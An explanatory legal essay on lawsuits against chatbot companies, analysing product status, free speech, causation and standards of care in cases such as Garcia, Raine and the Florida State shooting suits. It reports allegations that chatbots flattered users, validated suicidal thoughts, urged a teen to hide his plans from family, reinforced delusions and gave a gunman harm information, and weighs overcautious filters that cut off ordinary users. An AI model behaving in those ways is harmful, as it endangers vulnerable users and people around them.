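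A legislature that made companies responsible for their AI's carelessness, as Widen and Koopman propose for vehicles, could list the AI separately on the verdict form and have the judge add its share of fault to the company's. Courts already do this for employees. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer. The court combined the shares, and the 64 percent total passed the state's 60 percent threshold for joint and several liability. In the manuscript case, the company's 40 percent and the AI's 15 percent would total 55 percent. In a state with a 51 percent threshold, the author could then collect the full $90,000 from the company even if the editor had no money.

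## Chatbot cases: the same doctrines without a human driver to compare

American families have sued chatbot companies over suicides and killings. Their main claims are the ones plaintiffs bring against carmakers: defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The harm is less direct than when a driverless taxi hits someone, though, because a chatbot only produces text, which can contribute to a death through what someone does after reading it.

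All three positions on liability face more difficulties in chatbot cases. The company can argue that a person's own decision caused the harm, or that the output is speech protected by the US Constitution. Jurors know how a careful person drives, but they have no careful human to compare with a chatbot, because nobody has ever had the job of helping hundreds of millions of people with homework and recipes and hearing their late-night confidences.

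### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability covers only products, and courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable for what the book said. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools, and suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product. A chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts, because it produces words but is also software that people use as a tool.

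Judges have split over social media for similar reasons. In 2023 a California state judge thought Facebook was closer to a service than a product. The same year, a federal judge in California examined the platforms feature by feature and held that defects in their functions could support product claims. The European Union's new directive settles the question by counting software as a product.

### What the *Garcia* order decided

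*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the first prominent American ruling on a chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose "Characters" imitate fictional people, celebrities and others. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. The defendants moved to dismiss the case before anyone presented evidence, so Judge Anne Conway had to assume Garcia's allegations were true.

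Conway held that the app is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, which are expression, but also about the app's design. She alleged that it did not check ages, lacked a way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its Characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

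It is unclear where this line falls for learned behavior. An age check is separate from anything the chatbot writes, but mannerisms such as stuttering exist only in the text, and Conway listed them with the design choices. If a trained tendency to sound human is part of the design, a trained tendency to agree with the user could be too, though a company would argue that agreeing with someone is expressing an idea.

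The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Conway let them rely on their users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output is speech, leaving the question open. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI model. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis "cursory" in its account of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The criticism has some force, since readers can find ideas in a text regardless of who or what produced it. But Conway faulted the companies for relying on analogies to video games and social media without explaining why they fit.

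The judge found no authority for basing a negligence duty on the company's control over its app. She relied instead on a general Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk, and can control it, must take care. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Secondary accounts of the order differ. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* has a title broader than Conway's holding, while Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* keeps her distinction between design and expression. Conway rejected the founders' objection to the court's jurisdiction only for the time being, and allowed them to raise it again after 90 days of evidence-gathering. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* overstates this as piercing the corporate veil, which would expose the founders to liability for their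 company's acts. She also let the claims against Google proceed, partly because its employees had studied the dangers of such models. Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that she could not consider evidence of what Google did afterwards to correct the problems.

The parties later settled on confidential terms, according to swspeech.pages.dev, so the order remains one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which other courts may follow or ignore.

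### OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product

The same question is before another federal court in Florida. On April 17, 2025, a student killed two people at Florida State University. Victims and relatives have sued OpenAI because he had used its chatbot, ChatGPT, beforehand. In October 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three of these suits. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product, much less a defective one, and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information.

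OpenAI's best precedent is the line of cases that includes the mushroom encyclopedia case. A dangerous fact is not a manufactured object, whether it appears in a chatbot's answer or a book. The plaintiffs can reply that they are challenging how the system works. *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (Brown, 2026) quotes the widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the men who died, as alleging that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" or lacked a design that could recognize the threat. Unlike a book, software can examine its whole conversation with a user.

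Winning this argument would not end the cases, because a negligence claim does not require a product. The widow has also told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### What was learned and what was written in *Raine*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. In their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that the chatbot validated his darkest thoughts, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. They allege that it was working exactly as OpenAI had designed it to, so the case concerns its design rather than a malfunction.

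The complaint centers on behavior that engineers call sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Chatbots can learn this tendency without anyone writing a rule for it, because developers commonly train them on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, because the update was too agreeable, and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. The withdrawal shows that a developer can detect and reduce this tendency, but it does not show that Adam's version was defective, because he died before the update came out.

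People at OpenAI made other choices in writing. According to the parents, ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to quit the conversation. In February 2025 it allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. A lawyer can ask who wrote these changes and why. But if OpenAI implemented them through training, restoring the old rule would not by itself restore the old behavior.

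The table shows the alternatives that the parents' criticisms suggest, sorted into choices around the model and choices in it.

| Alleged defect | Possible alternative | Part of the system |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic stop | A filter that interrupts conversations about self-harm | Around the model |
| Stored memories of intimate details | No lasting memory of a user's distress | Around the model |
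| Encouragement to keep talking at any hour | Limits on long sessions | Around the model |
| Loss of the refusal rule | The earlier rule, with retraining to match | Both |
| Excessive agreement | A training objective that penalizes flattery | In the model |
| Human-like displays of empathy | Training toward a more neutral manner | In the model |

The automatic stop is the easiest alternative design to prove. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the allegation that OpenAI already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm. An expert could run Adam's messages through a filter and see when it would have triggered, but would have to train a less agreeable model before testing one.

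An earlier version of a chatbot could also serve as an alternative design that has already been built. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose* describes a suit in which the teenager's parents allege that older versions of ChatGPT sometimes refused questions about drug use that GPT-4o answered. The parents would still have to show that an older version would have refused their son's questions.

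### What would an automatic stop cost?

Suppose a filter scans 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 involve someone in serious danger. It catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, or about 100,000 conversations. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged conversations involve someone in serious danger.

If the filter ends the conversation, it also cuts off those 100,000 people, among them novelists, worried friends and people who feel better for having talked. OpenAI could add that a refusal may leave a suicidal person more alone, which is the best argument for its 2024 instruction. If the filter only blocks harmful information and displays a crisis line, a false alarm does very little harm. This milder alternative should pass the risk-utility test more easily, but the parents would have a harder time showing that it would have saved their son. If they did show that the design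 caused his death, *Barker* would shift the burden of proof to OpenAI.

### The coordinated California cases

*Raine* is one of twelve lawsuits that Judge Stephen Murphy grouped on February 3, 2026, in the San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported the grouping, and Adam's parents opposed it. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the allegations, including that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Several plaintiffs are living users who say ChatGPT harmed their mental health.

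The original petition alleges that the same version of ChatGPT was involved in eight of the cases, so the plaintiffs can share expensive experts. Murphy paused the lawsuits, including any further challenges to the complaints, until a trial judge took over, so his order does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or was defective. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

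### Would a different reply have prevented the death?

In the taxi case, an expert can replay the crash with different software because the pedestrian would have stepped into the road anyway. In a conversation, each reply affects the user's next message, so nobody knows what the user would have written after the first changed reply. An expert can show that a safer chatbot would have answered differently, but not what would then have happened to the user.

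The plaintiffs have to rely on other evidence, such as what the user said about wanting help. According to his parents, Adam wrote that he wanted someone to find out and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him to keep his intentions from his family. A jury that believes this could reasonably infer that a better reply would have given his family a chance to intervene. A company can answer that many people have suicidal thoughts for reasons that predate their use of a chatbot.

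Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court made an exception where a defendant's negligence had caused a mental condition that left the victim unable to resist the impulse. That exception is hard to apply to someone who was already unwell and whose family says months of conversation with a chatbot made him worse. The families may have a better argument that self-harm safeguards exist to prevent suicide, so a company that should have had one cannot easily call the death unforeseeable.

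### Misuse, terms of use, age and illness

OpenAI has argued in *Raine* that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT caused his death (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Under *Daly*, misuse defeats a product claim completely only if it was unforeseeable. OpenAI would struggle to show that a teenager asking about suicide was unforeseeable, since it had written instructions for such conversations.

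OpenAI's terms of use required people under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited users from getting around its safeguards. The terms give OpenAI some evidence that a user was careless, but they also show that it expected minors to use ChatGPT and some users to evade its protections. They are even weaker as a contract, because minors can generally cancel their agreements, as Sewell's mother sought to do on his behalf. People whom a user attacks usually haven't agreed to the terms at all.

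A jury assigning fault to a teenager would normally ask how a reasonably careful person of that age would have behaved. American courts usually hold mentally ill adults to the ordinary standard of care, but some are more lenient when the ill person is the victim. Some also refuse to reduce damages when a hospital failed to prevent a patient's suicide, because preventing it was the hospital's job. OpenAI can fairly reply that it never had custody of anyone, and the families can reply that a product for the general public will reach many people who are ill. California's AB 316 would not stop OpenAI from blaming the user.

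### When a user harms someone else

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits that followed. The executor of Adams's estate alleges in state court that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Soelberg's estate alleges in federal court that the chatbot validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that on April 13, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to have the federal case wait for the state case, because he doubted that the state case would resolve every issue.

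Two juries could therefore consider the same conversations, one in a suit on behalf of a woman who had no part in them and the other in a suit on behalf of the man who killed her. As in *Benavides*, the innocent victim has a much stronger claim to full compensation, even though the alleged defect is the same.

How much a company owes for a user's crime also depends on the state. Suppose a victim loses $1,000,000, of which $200,000 is economic loss, and a jury assigns 70 percent of the fault to the attacker and 30 percent to the company. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a California appeals court held that the state's mixed rule applies even when the other wrongdoer is a criminal. The company would therefore owe all of the economic loss and 30 percent of the rest, or $440,000. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court did not let businesses shift fault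 to a gunman who had shot a customer in their parking lot. Under that rule, the company would owe the full $1,000,000. OpenAI could argue that a store owes its customers a duty that a chatbot company does not owe to strangers.

Before a jury divides any fault, the victim must show that the company owed a duty. OpenAI says it could not have known what the Florida State gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Brown agrees that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously suggest murder. But Martin (2026) reports in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* that, according to state authorities, the chatbot gave the gunman information about causing the most harm. The full conversations matter because questions that seem harmless individually may be alarming together.

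OpenAI made a similar argument on December 7, 2026, when it asked federal courts to dismiss lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn about a patient's threats. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures suggest that the safeguards often worked, but they may also help the plaintiffs, like the Autopilot warnings in *Benavides*. The plaintiffs can ask why OpenAI did not act on what its system detected when it refused the same person more than 1,800 times.

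A woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her included a claim of negligent entrustment in her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Negligent entrustment is the rule that makes someone liable for lending a car to a person they know to be dangerous. The claim lets her focus on OpenAI's decision to keep serving him instead of on how it trained the model. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked. The order did not decide whether the company was liable.

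### Which standard of care?

The *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026) over the Florida State shooting opens with a remark by Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. Widen and Koopman make this comparison for cars, but it works only if people agree on what kind of person to imagine. A librarian who answers one factual question has probably done nothing wrong, but a friend who hears every question for months might be expected to notice a pattern.

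Some plaintiffs would compare the chatbot with a counselor or a doctor. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of negligent undertaking, under which someone who starts to help another person must do it carefully. The parents in the overdose case accuse OpenAI of giving medical advice without a license. A good counselor would take repeated talk of suicide seriously and involve other people, but the law does not require this of everyone who gives advice. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could argue for the same treatment more plausibly than Character.AI could for the chatbot Sewell used, which presented itself as a licensed therapist.

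A reasonable-developer standard is ordinary negligence applied to the company's decisions. It suits the allegations about the refusal rule and about what Adam's parents call compressed safety testing before GPT-4o's release. It also fits Conway's ruling that a company must take care with risks it creates and can control. But the families would need internal records and expert witnesses, the industry has few settled practices for a jury to use as a benchmark, and a careful developer could escape liability even for a terrible reply.

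Under the consumer-expectations test, a developer can be liable without proof of carelessness if its homework chatbot helps a child plan his death. Most people would expect a homework helper not to do this, and jurors could reach that conclusion without expert testimony. *Soule* limits the test to cases of that kind. The test is less useful when a chatbot slowly reinforces a delusion, because many people want an agreeable companion and may not know how much agreement is safe. For now, the most workable approach is probably to use consumer expectations for flagrantly harmful replies and the reasonable-developer standard for most other claims. Both would be easier to apply if developers published how often their chatbots fail in conversations with people in crisis.

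### How enterprise liability would handle these cases

Enterprise liability would remove the need to choose a standard of care and give OpenAI a financial reason to study the effects of long conversations on vulnerable people.

But causation is much harder to establish for a chatbot than for a taxi. According to the lawyers' petition, filed with the San Francisco County Superior Court, ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. If they died by suicide at the national rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, about 9,500 of them would die that way each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. A fund that paid for all of those deaths would be a form of life insurance. If it paid only when the chatbot had contributed, its administrators would have to examine the conversations and decide whether the replies made things worse, which is close to asking whether the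 replies were defective.

A company that had to pay whenever a troubled user came to harm might also stop its chatbot from discussing distress at all, even with users it helps. If courts decide that chatbot output is speech, liability without fault would be the hardest of the three positions to defend. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court barred states from imposing such liability on publishers even for defamation.

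Uthmeier has proposed a narrower law. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, it would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots participate in crimes. A court applying it to the Florida State shooting would still have to decide whether answering the gunman's questions counted as participation.
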